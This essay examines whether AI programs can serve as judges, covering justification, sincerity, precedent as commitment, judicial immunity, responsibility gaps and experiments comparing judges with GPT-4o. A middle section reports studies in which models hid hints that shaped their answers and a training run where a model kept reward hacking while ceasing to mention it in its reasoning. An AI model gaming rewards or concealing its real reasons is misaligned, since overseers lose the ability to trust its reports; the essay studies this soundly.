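The four pages explaining the eviction can serve three purposes. They can justify the order by giving considerations that show it is right. They can report how the order came about, so that the tenant learns what actually counted against her. They can also commit the court, because a judge who says that "caused" means "made the difference" has told every other tenant how the court will read the statute. People call all of these "giving reasons". Readers usually take a judge's opinion to do all three, but a program might do one without the others.

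### Reasons on paper

Justifying the order is the easiest of these for a program. Whether 2,300 is more than two months' rent does not depend on who did the arithmetic. An argument about the meaning of "caused" is equally good whoever wrote it. American judges often sign opinions that a law clerk drafted.

Volokh (2019) requires a machine judge only to give reasons that support its result. He deliberately does not require it to explain why it reached that result. He suggests that such a machine might write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how likely each opinion was to persuade the evaluators, and adopt the result whose opinion scored highest.

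For the tenant, the program would write one opinion that evicts her and another that lets her stay. Suppose it estimated that the first would persuade seven retired judges in ten and the second only four. It would then evict her, and she could check every line of the winning opinion. But she would have lost because the program expected the opinion in her favor to persuade fewer judges. The justification would therefore affect the result, but only through its power to persuade. The law would still have some influence, since good legal arguments tend to persuade retired judges.

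Volokh also expects machine judges to write more than human ones. Human judges decide many motions in a single line, and litigants accept this because they trust the judge's character or because the court has no time to write more. A machine has no character to trust, so people could accept its rulings only if its written justifications persuaded them. He thinks this could eventually make machines more credible than judges who merely announce what they think.

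### Whether the justification caused the decision

The tenant may want to know what happened in her case as well as whether someone can defend the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post about generative AI in government, describes accountability as a kind of narrative. Officials owe people an account of how the facts led to the action, and people worry when part of that account is missing.

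Tasioulas examines in four steps what such an account would require. He first asks whether an explanation is available at all. A supplier may keep its program secret to protect its property, or a court may fear that people would game it. With systems that learn from data, even the engineers may be unable to say why the system produced a particular output. He then asks whether ordinary people could follow the explanation, because a tenant gains little from a correct account that only a specialist can understand.

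The next question is whether the explanation is the kind that justifies the decision. Tasioulas considers Lex Machina, a system that apparently forecasts the outcomes of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. Its data cover more than 100,000 past cases and include the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. An engineer could explain one of its forecasts fully, and in plain words, without mentioning patent law.

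A program that produces four pages of sound law seems to pass all three tests, if we accept them as its explanation. So Tasioulas finally asks whether the justification helped bring about the decision. If it did not, he calls it "a fool's gold version" of a reason, added afterwards, when something else caused the decision. He notes that sometimes one system makes the decision and a separate one writes the explanation.

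This matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose the tenant's program has picked up a pattern from old cases and tends to rule against people who file their papers late at night. It then writes a legal argument for whatever result the pattern produces. The argument in the tenant's four pages may still be sound. But if an appeal court corrected its reading of "caused", the correction would not change the result of the next case, because that reading did not decide hers. Other tenants also could not use the statute to predict how their cases would be decided. Tasioulas similarly argues that when the law really guides officials, people can foresee decisions by thinking about the law, without having to study how officials tend to behave.

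Volokh could reply that such a program would fail his test because it would eventually evict someone who owed nothing, and no opinion could make that persuasive. This reply is good for clear cases, but in close cases a skilful program could write a persuasive opinion for either side, so it might decide thousands of them by time of filing without anyone noticing.

Volokh illustrates his view with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh would prefer Robby, even though only Hal follows rules in the ordinary sense. He is answering Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who draw on Wittgenstein to argue that following a rule means taking part in a form of life. They doubt that a machine with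 no childhood or adolescence could do so.

### Predicting what a judge would write

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who also questioned role-reversibility, makes a broader claim than Tasioulas does. The paper argues that no computer system of the kind we know could decide a case on the right sort of basis, however accurate it became.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a Martian that knows where every particle is and how the laws of physics will move it. In a deterministic universe, the Martian can predict, word for word, the judgment that a court's printer will produce. He adds a "syntax monster", which makes the same prediction from patterns in existing texts. Suppose a society lets the monster replace its judges, and the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the only true answer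 is that certain strings of characters tend to follow certain others. Tom wanted to know what justified the order, and that answer offers no justification.

The monster could do an economist's work well, because a market forecast only has to be right. A ruling also has to rest on something that could count as a justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets this requirement low so that nobody can accuse him of holding machines to a standard that human courts fail. The justification does not have to succeed. An official who says "there is a rule, so I applied it" meets the requirement, and so does a tyrant who acts on a whim.

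Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply to Volokh is most convincing for hard cases. If lawyers could defend either reading of "caused", there may be no right answer until the court rules. The ruling is then right partly because it came from a process people can defend. That is easier to do for a process that weighs reasons than for one that consults patterns in old texts, even if somebody can write a good argument for each result afterwards. Volokh tests for persuasion because lawyers disagree about what is correct, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi sees the same disagreement as a reason to care about the process.

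The argument depends on the premise that these systems only ever predict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi writes that when people say a program decides which posts break a website's rules, they mean it predicts what a human moderator would decide. He thinks better data and faster computers will make the predictions more accurate, but they will still be predictions.

Current systems fit this description less well. Many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Developers also train them partly by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have written the same words. Suppose the tenant's program starts by writing that the exception applies only if the landlord's default made the difference. It then subtracts 400 from 2,700, compares the resulting 2,300 with two months' rent (1,800), and concludes that she must leave. If someone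 changes the cost of the heaters to 1,000, the subtraction gives 1,700 and the conclusion changes too. The low standard requires a rule, and here a rule seems to affect the result.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that every word in these steps is still a product of correlations, but he rejects a similar argument about people. When critics say that human reasoning is only chemistry in the brain, he replies that reasoning happens at the level of conscious thought, which most philosophers believe we cannot reduce to the chemistry beneath it. Someone could say the same of the program's written steps and the statistics beneath them. He denies that programs have such a higher level, but mainly because he sees them as predictors, which is the point in dispute. He cannot rely on their lack of consciousness, because he says his argument would apply even to a conscious machine.

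A more modest version of his objection survives. A program may write out a chain of legal reasoning that plays no part in how it reaches its answer. Researchers can test whether this happens.

### Tests of models' written reasoning

One method is to add a detail that should not affect the answer to a question and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.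 In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

Both models are now old, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training error that provides more recent evidence. The error concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could score better by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took one.

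Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often.

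Nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so an inspector could have learned a good deal by reading it. But the error shows that training can make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does, even when nobody intends this. Developers who trained a program to pass Volokh's test might have the same problem, because they would be rewarding opinions for persuading retired judges, and an opinion is more persuasive if it leaves out an improper influence. A court that wanted to know how its program decided would do better to examine reasoning that nobody had rewarded for looking good. It would also have to test the program on legal cases, where an improper influence may be harder to spot than a planted hint.

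Even untouched reasoning may not be a reliable record, because some models can alter it on request. Cheng reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of a model's ability to control its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### The charge of a double standard

Human judges, some of whom admit to deciding by hunch, might do badly on such tests too. Volokh thinks people often cannot say with confidence why they reached a judgment, especially about whether to believe a witness. If so, a machine that writes supporting reasons after reaching a decision does what judges already do.

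The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues develop this into a general argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They review evidence that human decision-making is often opaque, and worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans can be. Consistent with this, people in three of the experiments in Bonezzi (2022) demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), Bonezzi's team attributes this to our mistaken belief that we understand how other people make decisions.

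Courts also leave far more unexplained than their published opinions suggest. In the term that began in October 2006, the United States Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. When it refuses to hear a case, it typically gives no reason.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises to reject it. The first is that opaque programs are at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparent programs. The second premise is easier to doubt, since people can reasonably complain about a dirty river even if their wells are just as dirty. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, identifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

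There is also a practical reason to ask more of programs than of judges, since testers can rerun a program with one fact changed, as Volokh noted. A ministry that installs a program without testing it for hidden influences therefore has less excuse than one that appoints a judge, whose mind nobody can inspect.

The double-standard argument is weaker against Tasioulas, because he asks what kind of explanation a decision has as well as how much of it people can see. He would find even a fully transparent program inadequate if no legal rule had affected its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that if judges do not decide for reasons either, then human courts are worse than we thought, but that does not make machine courts acceptable.

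### Whether a judge must believe the stated reasons

Lawyers debated whether judicial opinions must be honest long before anyone proposed machine judges. *Remarks of Gillian E. Metzger* takes for granted that candour is good. Judges give reasons so that others can try to refute them, and nobody can refute a reason the judge keeps to himself.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives candour less weight. In *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009), he discusses the idea that judges decide by hunch, and concludes that many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. They present the decision as compelled by law, although justice, policy or even pity may have moved the judge. He allows that it might be better if opinions described how judges really decided, but he thinks that as long as they mostly do not, people exaggerate the importance of candour.

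Even an honest judicial opinion can leave much of the reasoning hidden. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* gives the hypothetical example of a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison*, a famous 1803 case, requires it. The judge sincerely believes this, but informed readers may have no idea how *Marbury* applies to the new case.

A judge who evicts the tenant with an argument about "caused" that he thinks is wrong is lying to her. He isn't lying if he starts from a hunch and then checks it against the statute, because he believes what he writes. *Thinking like a lawyer* mentions that conventional judges speak of judgments that "will not write", meaning that they could not write a convincing opinion for the result they wanted. If a judge changes his mind for this reason, the written argument determined the outcome, even though it came after his initial view.

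Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, give two grounds for expecting written reasons to discipline judges: writing encourages more deliberate thinking, and judges who publish their reasons are more accountable for them. So to satisfy Tasioulas's last question, it should be enough that the judge would have ruled differently if the reasons had failed, even if the reasons did not come first. A program could satisfy this too, provided it actually abandoned a result whenever the argument for it failed.

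Volokh agrees that we would condemn a judge who chose a result to please the voters or to win promotion. But he says that a machine judge has no "real views", so it cannot believe its reasons and can be neither sincere nor insincere. Sincerity therefore seems to require an agent with beliefs, though the agent need not be human.

It is harder to say how much the tenant loses without sincerity. Sincerity protects her from a judge who hides a motive such as advancing his career, and a machine has no career to advance. It would not protect her from a judge who was influenced by a dislike of her accent without knowing it, and a program that people can test may serve her better there. But if she wants somebody to tell her the truth as they see it, a program with no view of its own cannot do that, even if its text closely matches what produced its decision.

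### Reasons as commitments

Giving a reason can commit the giver in future decisions as well as report how a past one came about. Schauer explored this commitment in a law review article, "Giving Reasons" (1995), and restated the idea in *Thinking like a lawyer*. He starts from the observation that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised if a friend asks him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse, but he then has to explain how the charities differ or say that he is out of money.

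A court that gives reasons is in the same position. Suppose another tenant at the same rent owes 2,000 after spending 400 on heaters because her landlord ignored a broken boiler. If he had fixed it, she would have owed 1,600, less than two months' rent. The court has said that "caused" means "made the difference", so it should let her stay. If it evicts her, it must show how her case differs or admit that it has changed its mind. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on both.

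Courts sometimes break these promises. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the United States Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that barred people from owning houses because of their race. The Constitution restricts the state and the agreements were private, but the Court reasoned that a private act becomes the state's act when the state's courts enforce it. Courts also routinely enforce private wills, contracts and property rights, and the Supreme Court was not willing to treat all of these as acts of the state. Schauer suggests that a court that abandons a reason like this never took it very seriously. Courts often give narrow reasons, or none, partly because they may be held to the reasons they give.

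Unlike a sound argument on paper, a commitment must belong to someone, though not necessarily to whoever wrote the reasons. It belongs mainly to the court, because when the judge in the tenant's case retires, his reading of "caused" remains a precedent that his successor has to follow, distinguish or overturn.

A program might treat both tenants consistently without having committed itself to anything. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a standard from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, under which people who give reasons take on commitments, can lose the right to a claim when it clashes with something else they have said, and are bound by how they repair or withdraw it. Muhammad asks whether a language model that explains itself meets this standard or only produces "reason-shaped prose". Suppose the tenant's program read "caused" one way on Monday and the other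 way on Tuesday. The two texts would conflict, but if nothing in the system had to respond to the conflict, the program would not have broken a commitment.

Engineers could supply part of what is missing by giving the program all its earlier rulings and having it follow or distinguish them. A court run by people could also adopt the program's opinions as precedents, and so take on the commitments in them, as it does with an opinion that a law clerk drafted. A tenant could then complain to the court if a later ruling ignored the precedent. Schauer's account does not require whoever keeps the commitment to be human. But for a machine to keep commitments of its own, others would have to be able to hold it to them, and a good record of consistency would not be enough to show that they could.

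### Three judges with different reasons

If a court can have commitments that belong to no particular judge, it may also have reasons that no judge accepts. Legal scholars call the best-known puzzle of this kind the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager did much to draw attention to it. Suppose the tenant sues her landlord before three judges over his promise to replace the boiler by October. He owes her damages only if his promise was a binding contract and he broke it.

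| | Was there a contract? | Did he break his promise? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge B thinks the landlord did enough by repairing the old boiler. Judge C thinks he broke his word, but that he had given only a friendly assurance. The landlord wins by two to one if the judges vote on the result, but the tenant wins if they vote on each question and apply the law to the answers. Every judge is being logical, yet the court's ruling depends on how it counts the votes.

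In this version one judge, A, accepts all the reasons for making the landlord pay. If a third question is added, it is possible that no judge accepts them all. Suppose the landlord is liable only if the missing boiler also cost the tenant money. Judge A finds a contract and a breach but no loss, Judge B finds a contract and a loss but no breach, and Judge C finds a breach and a loss but no contract. Contract, breach and loss each have a majority of two to one, so a court that votes question by question would order the landlord to pay. Its opinion would be consistent, although all three judges believe that he owes nothing.

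In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is general. No method of combining judgments on connected questions can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any mixture of consistent individual views, gives each judge equal weight, treats every question in the same way, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. A court has to give up at least one of them.

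Courts usually vote on the result, which prevents an order that every judge opposes, but the judges in the majority may not share a reason for it. American appeal courts normally issue a single majority opinion, but *Thinking like a lawyer* notes that judges who accept only the result can write separately, and that sometimes no opinion has a majority. British judges traditionally each gave their own opinion and left later lawyers to work out what most of them had agreed on. In the boiler case, a later tenant who wants to know whether such a promise binds a landlord will find that two judges said it does, even though the landlord won. Separate opinions let every judge publish reasons they believe, but give other tenants less guidance.

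Juries face the same difficulty, since jurors can vote the same way for different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this the only objection he may need to keep worrying about. One of his tentative replies is that each juror's vote has a rationale even if the verdict does not. Another is to treat the verdict as if it had a rationale, much as people attribute decisions to a company. This leaves open whether a group can be responsible for what it decides.

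His point about individual votes also helps with the three judges. Each finding in the question-by-question opinion has two judges who believe and can defend it, although nobody accepts the conclusion. When the eviction order took effect, nobody had considered any line of the program's four pages. So a defender of human judges can still say that somebody should hold each reason in a ruling. Requiring one person to accept all of them is harder to defend, because it would also condemn some rulings by panels of conscientious judges.

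## How much responsibility judges bear, and who else could bear it

Judges face very few consequences for getting things wrong. The tenant could not have sued her judge even if he had ruled against her out of spite. A sceptic might conclude that the responsibility people value in human judges is largely a fiction, and that a court would lose little more than a signature by replacing the judge with the program.

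### Immunity from lawsuits

Meliniotis quotes an 1827 judgment on judges' freedom from lawsuits, *Garnett v Ferrand And Another*, which arose because a coroner turned someone out of a room where he was about to hold an inquest. The law has changed little since. In the Privy Council's *Devendranath Hurnam v PV Veerabudren* (2026), a litigant in Mauritius claimed about £16,000 from a magistrate he accused of yelling at him and making a derogatory noise during an argument about the time of a hearing. The Privy Council dismissed his claim and held that an allegation of malice made no difference. It reasoned that immunity protects judges' independence and also stops disappointed litigants from attacking a ruling by suing the judge.

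American law protects judges at least as much. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) began in July 1971, when a mother petitioned Harold Stump, a county judge in Indiana, to let a doctor sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, Linda. She described Linda as "somewhat retarded", although Linda attended public school and moved up each year with her class, and complained that Linda had stayed out overnight with young men. Stump approved the petition the same day without holding a hearing, notifying Linda or appointing anyone to speak for her. Six days later Linda went into hospital believing she was having her appendix out. She learned that she had been sterilised about two years afterwards, when she had married and could not conceive.

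She sued the judge and lost by five votes to three. The majority held that a judge is liable only for acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". A probate judge who tried a criminal case would be liable, for example, but a criminal court judge who convicted someone of a nonexistent crime would not. No Indiana law had barred Stump's court from considering the petition, so he was immune however badly he had handled it. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart objected that there had been no litigants, no possible appeal and not "even the pretext of principled decisionmaking". Justice Lewis Powell added that judicial immunity had always rested on the assumption that people had other ways to challenge a ruling, and that Stump had left her without any.

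### What is left without liability

The usual reply to the sceptic is that judges remain answerable despite their immunity, and an Australian case supports this. In 2018 Judge Salvatore Vasta jailed a man known as Mr Stradford for contempt of court during a divorce case. Davison and Manera explain that Vasta wrongly believed another judge had already found Stradford in contempt. An appeal court set the order aside. The University of Melbourne's *Should you be allowed to sue a judge?* quotes the court's criticism of Vasta's reasons as "lacking in engagement with the issues of fact and law".

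According to SBS's *All judges have 'absolute immunity' from civil lawsuits, the High Court rules*, Stradford then won $309,000 in damages. He lost the award when the High Court of Australia held in *Commonwealth of Australia v Mr Stradford* (2025) that judges at every level are protected from such claims. The court also cleared the police, guards and prison officers who had held him, because they had a duty to carry out the judge's order. Stradford therefore received no damages, though he did get a public correction addressed to a named judge.

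Linda Sparkman did not get even that. Stump gave no reasons, and she did not know there was anything to appeal. A human being had signed the order, but that did not help her. A program that notified her and gave reasons she could challenge would have protected her better.

Judges can also face discipline, though seldom for their rulings. According to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, people made 3,279 complaints that year about judges, magistrates, tribunal members and coroners in England and Wales. Nearly two-thirds concerned a decision or the management of a case, but the disciplinary system deals only with personal misconduct, and only a court can correct a ruling. Eighty-nine office-holders received a sanction, under 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20,000 in post. Nineteen were removed, thirteen of them magistrates. The most common ground for a sanction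 was failing to meet sitting or training requirements, followed by delay. Legal Futures' *Formal warning for High Court judge over judgment delays* reports a case in which judgment came eleven months after the hearing. Removing a judge of that rank requires an address by both Houses of Parliament.

The American federal figures are lower still. U.S. Courts' *Table S-22 Judicial Complaints* (2025) lists 1,857 new complaints in the year to September 2025 and no censures, reprimands or suspensions. Chief judges dismissed 1,700 complaints in whole or in part, 1,454 of them at least partly because they challenged the ruling itself.

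Both sets of figures probably understate misconduct. Above the Law's *Just 2 Federal Law Clerks Filed Complaints Against Judges Last Year* (2026) reports that three American law clerks complained in 2023, while 106 described mistreatment in the judiciary's survey. Some judges leave before an inquiry ends, as 28 did in New York in 2025, according to Abusive Discretion's *NY Judicial Conduct Commission Releases 2025 Annual Report*. But even complete figures would show little about how well judges decide cases, because disciplinary bodies do not review rulings, to protect judges' independence.

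The judge therefore answers for the eviction mainly through his four pages and the possibility of an appeal. He writes the pages before anyone has challenged them. If the tenant appeals, the landlord's lawyer defends the ruling, and nobody questions the judge. Tasioulas calls a judge's answerability direct and personal, which seems to overstate it. The sceptic is right that much of what the tenant gets is a document, and that the program supplies one too. But unlike the program, the judge had to present the argument as his own view, under his own name, knowing that a higher court might publicly explain why it was wrong.

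On liability, the program could even be better for the tenant. Judges have immunity because fear of a lawsuit might distort their decisions, a risk that doesn't apply to a program. Parliament could require the program's supplier to compensate everyone the program wrongly evicts. But the supplier might then train the program to favour landlords if they were more likely to sue.

### Sharing the burden

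In *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), on which the *Stump* majority relied, the Supreme Court wrote that hard cases often leave a judge with "a painful sense of responsibility". Courts have long found ways to ease it. The legal historian James Whitman traced the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard for jurors to such feelings. As Chakravarti explains in *AI is showing up in court cases*, Christian jurors in the Middle Ages were afraid to judge and punish, which they thought was God's business. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase in recognition of this reluctance. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict also gives "moral comfort" to jurors who convict, because the twelve can share the responsibility.

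When a conviction must be unanimous, each juror is fully responsible for having agreed, not for just a twelfth of the decision, because any one of them could have blocked it. A majority vote dilutes responsibility more, since the verdict would often have been the same without a particular juror. Chakravarti, who studies juries, sees the history as a reason to keep them, because wrestling with doubt reminds jurors that they are responsible. That is plausible, as people rarely need comfort over decisions they do not feel are theirs. But the history also shows that a legal system can value responsible deciders without making anyone bear all the responsibility alone.

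Sentencing rules can take most of the choice away from judges. In 2004 Paul Cassell, an American federal judge, sentenced Weldon Angelos to 55 years in prison for carrying a gun while selling marijuana. Congress had fixed a minimum of five years for the first such offence and 25 for each further one, and the jury had convicted Angelos of three. Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", but he imposed it and asked the president to shorten it. He could explain why he had obeyed the law, but members of Congress had effectively set the sentence years earlier, without knowing that Angelos existed. Like a program's designers, they had only distal responsibility for what happened to him.

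In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which people can find no one to hold responsible and no one to argue with. She thought it could be tyrannical without having a tyrant. In a 1964 essay, she observed that the shifting of responsibility onto a system stops in a courtroom, where a defendant who says he was only a cog must explain why he became one. If courts are where people have to stop blaming the system, it seems worse for a court to blame its own system than for a tax office to do so.

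A person would still be in charge of the tenant's court as long as she could take her complaint to an official with the power to reopen the case. The court would come close to being ruled by nobody if her appeal went back to the same program and the staff could only tell her about its excellent record.

### An argument for welcoming some gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the worry about machines its usual name, the responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission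 report that divides the problem into five gaps, including having no one to account for a harm, no one to blame and no one to pay. The last of these already exists wherever human judges have immunity, as it did for Linda Sparkman, who knew which judge to blame but could not make him pay.

Most writers want to close responsibility gaps, but John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks people should welcome some of them. He starts from tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could and still fail one of them. Danaher borrows an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who thinks he married on a Friday and then learns that it was a Saturday drops the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York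 and chooses Aruba, he may still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicting desires, because the obligation a person did not meet stays with them as regret.

According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by pretending there was no conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Pretending means ignoring the truth. Handing the choice over may only move the distress to other people, such as the moderators who review horrific posts for Facebook. Those who accept responsibility suffer guilt and often unfair blame. A machine that cannot suffer could make the choice without distress. But people gain this relief only if they accept the resulting gap in responsibility and do not look for a human to hold responsible.

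Danaher restricts his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. One objection is that whoever hands a choice to a machine remains responsible for the outcome. He answers with the example of two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. They are responsible for going to arbitration, but he thinks this is separate from responsibility for where the arbitrator draws the line.

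### A sentencing decision

Danaher is mainly concerned with sharing out scarce resources, but sentencing can be tragic too. Suppose a driver, the only parent of two small children, glanced at her phone and killed a cyclist. The judge can send her to prison for two years and see her children go into care, or he can suspend the sentence and let the cyclist's widow see her go free. Whichever he chooses, he will fail somebody, and many people in town may think him heartless or soft.

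Letting a program choose the sentence would spare the judge guilt and blame. Danaher is right that this burden is real and that people often blame a judge merely for resolving a dilemma differently than they would have. But immunity already deals with part of the problem. A judge who picks one of two defensible sentences is not liable for the choice, although he must give reasons for it. Danaher makes a good argument for sparing judges blame, but he would need a further argument to excuse them from explaining themselves. Immunity does not remove the judge's guilt, but a court could lighten it by having three judges sentence together or by giving each judge fewer cases.

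The judge's regret may also do some good. If he cares about the children, he may delay the sentence for a week so that their grandmother can fetch them, or say in open court that they did nothing to deserve this. If Williams is right that their claim still stands after the decision, somebody should acknowledge it. A social worker could do so, but not on behalf of whoever imposed the sentence.

Danaher also suggests that designers might sometimes leave the trade-offs inside a system obscure, so that people do not have to confront them. This would be a poor way to sentence the driver, who, unlike the farmers, did not ask anyone to settle the matter for her. If she could not find out how the program weighted her children's interests, she could not tell whether they had affected her sentence at all, and her lawyer would have few grounds for appeal.

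Danaher's argument works better for other decisions made in a courthouse. Suppose forty tenants need the duty lawyer one morning, she has time for ten, and their cases are about equally urgent. There is little reason to give for choosing one tenant over another, and a clerk who has to choose may go home thinking about the thirty he turned away. A program could choose instead, or a lottery, which Danaher accepts when the claims are evenly balanced.

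### Courts, companies and artificial persons

A group might answer for a ruling when no individual does. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A court can meet these conditions even when, as in the puzzle of the three judges, its ruling matches no single member's view. It can also outlast its members, admit that an earlier ruling was wrong, and overturn it.

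But a court understands a case only through its members and the way they work together. If the ministry sent every eviction to the program and no judge read the results, the court would have authority over the tenant's case without understanding it. To answer for her eviction, the court would need members who could follow the argument about the word "caused" and would reopen the case if they found it wrong.

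The company that supplied the program could pay her compensation, which the judge does not have to do. It could also employ lawyers to study her complaint. But the company could answer for the ruling only if those lawyers had the power to change it, and few people would want a contractor's staff revising court orders. The company would also have to put the law ahead of its contract with the ministry, even when admitting a mistake might lose it the next contract.

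Another proposal is to give the program legal standing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical purposes and can divide up as they like. Their main precedent is maritime law. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets claimants sue the ship, and a court can sell it to pay them. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court might seize an AI system's money or shut down its software. The system would need a stable identity, perhaps through a public register, so that people could find it. The paper is particularly concerned with a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

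This could close the gap over compensation, but a court that sells a ship for ramming a pier cannot ask the ship why it did so. The ship is liable without being answerable, the reverse of a judge's position. To answer as a judge does, an artificial system would have to be the same system when the tenant complained as when it ruled, rule for the reasons it gave, recognise a good objection to them, and decide later cases differently as a result. Tasioulas would add that it must have been able to withhold its support from the law.

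### Present machines and possible ones

Meliniotis goes further than Tasioulas, who does not rule out that some possible machine could make commitments. Meliniotis writes that AI will lack the quality that makes judgment human "however sophisticated its performance may become", and that it has "no first-person standpoint". But his grounds, pattern-matching and a lack of belief, are at most facts about existing systems. He also uses "ChatGPT" as shorthand for any fully autonomous system, which makes it easy to mistake a claim about one product for a claim about every possible machine. To rule out every possible machine, he would have to say what a commitment requires and show that no machine could ever meet those requirements.

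According to Danaher, List has since argued that some AI systems resemble group agents and might bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. If a court can be responsible without having a conscious mind of its own, a lack of consciousness does not obviously disqualify a machine. The natural reply is that a court has conscious members and the machine has none, so the comparison holds only if the court's responsibility does not depend on its members' consciousness. Leibo and colleagues would set that question aside, because they think communities decide, rather than discover, who counts as a person. A parliament could declare that the program owes tenants an answer, but the declaration would not make the program able to give one.

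Even a machine that could commit itself might not be free to keep its commitments, because its owner could retrain it overnight. It might then read "caused" the other way and defend the new reading just as firmly. A machine judge would need protection from whoever controlled its software, much as human judges need protection from litigants. But a government that gave it this protection would lose an easy way to correct the machine's mistakes.

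## What experiments show about machine rulings and how people receive them

In the tenant's case, the judge and the program write the same four pages. When researchers gave judges and language models the same case files, though, the two often decided differently, mainly because most of the models kept closer to the law. A judge who departs from the law may be correcting an injustice or making a mistake, and the results alone rarely show which. Other researchers have asked members of the public how fair they find machine rulings.

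### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn prepared one of these case files for an experiment with 31 US federal judges, published in 2016. They based the file on the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported the Bosnian Serb army while it attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. The 31 judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction of a fictional defendant in a similar position.

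Half the judges received an earlier tribunal decision that made specific direction unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that required it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, and others about a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The law on aiding and abetting gave the judges no obvious reason to treat the two men differently.

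In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, and replaced the longest documents with summaries because the model could not process all the material at once. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, including 91 students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later.

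| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding the conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing it | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing it | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

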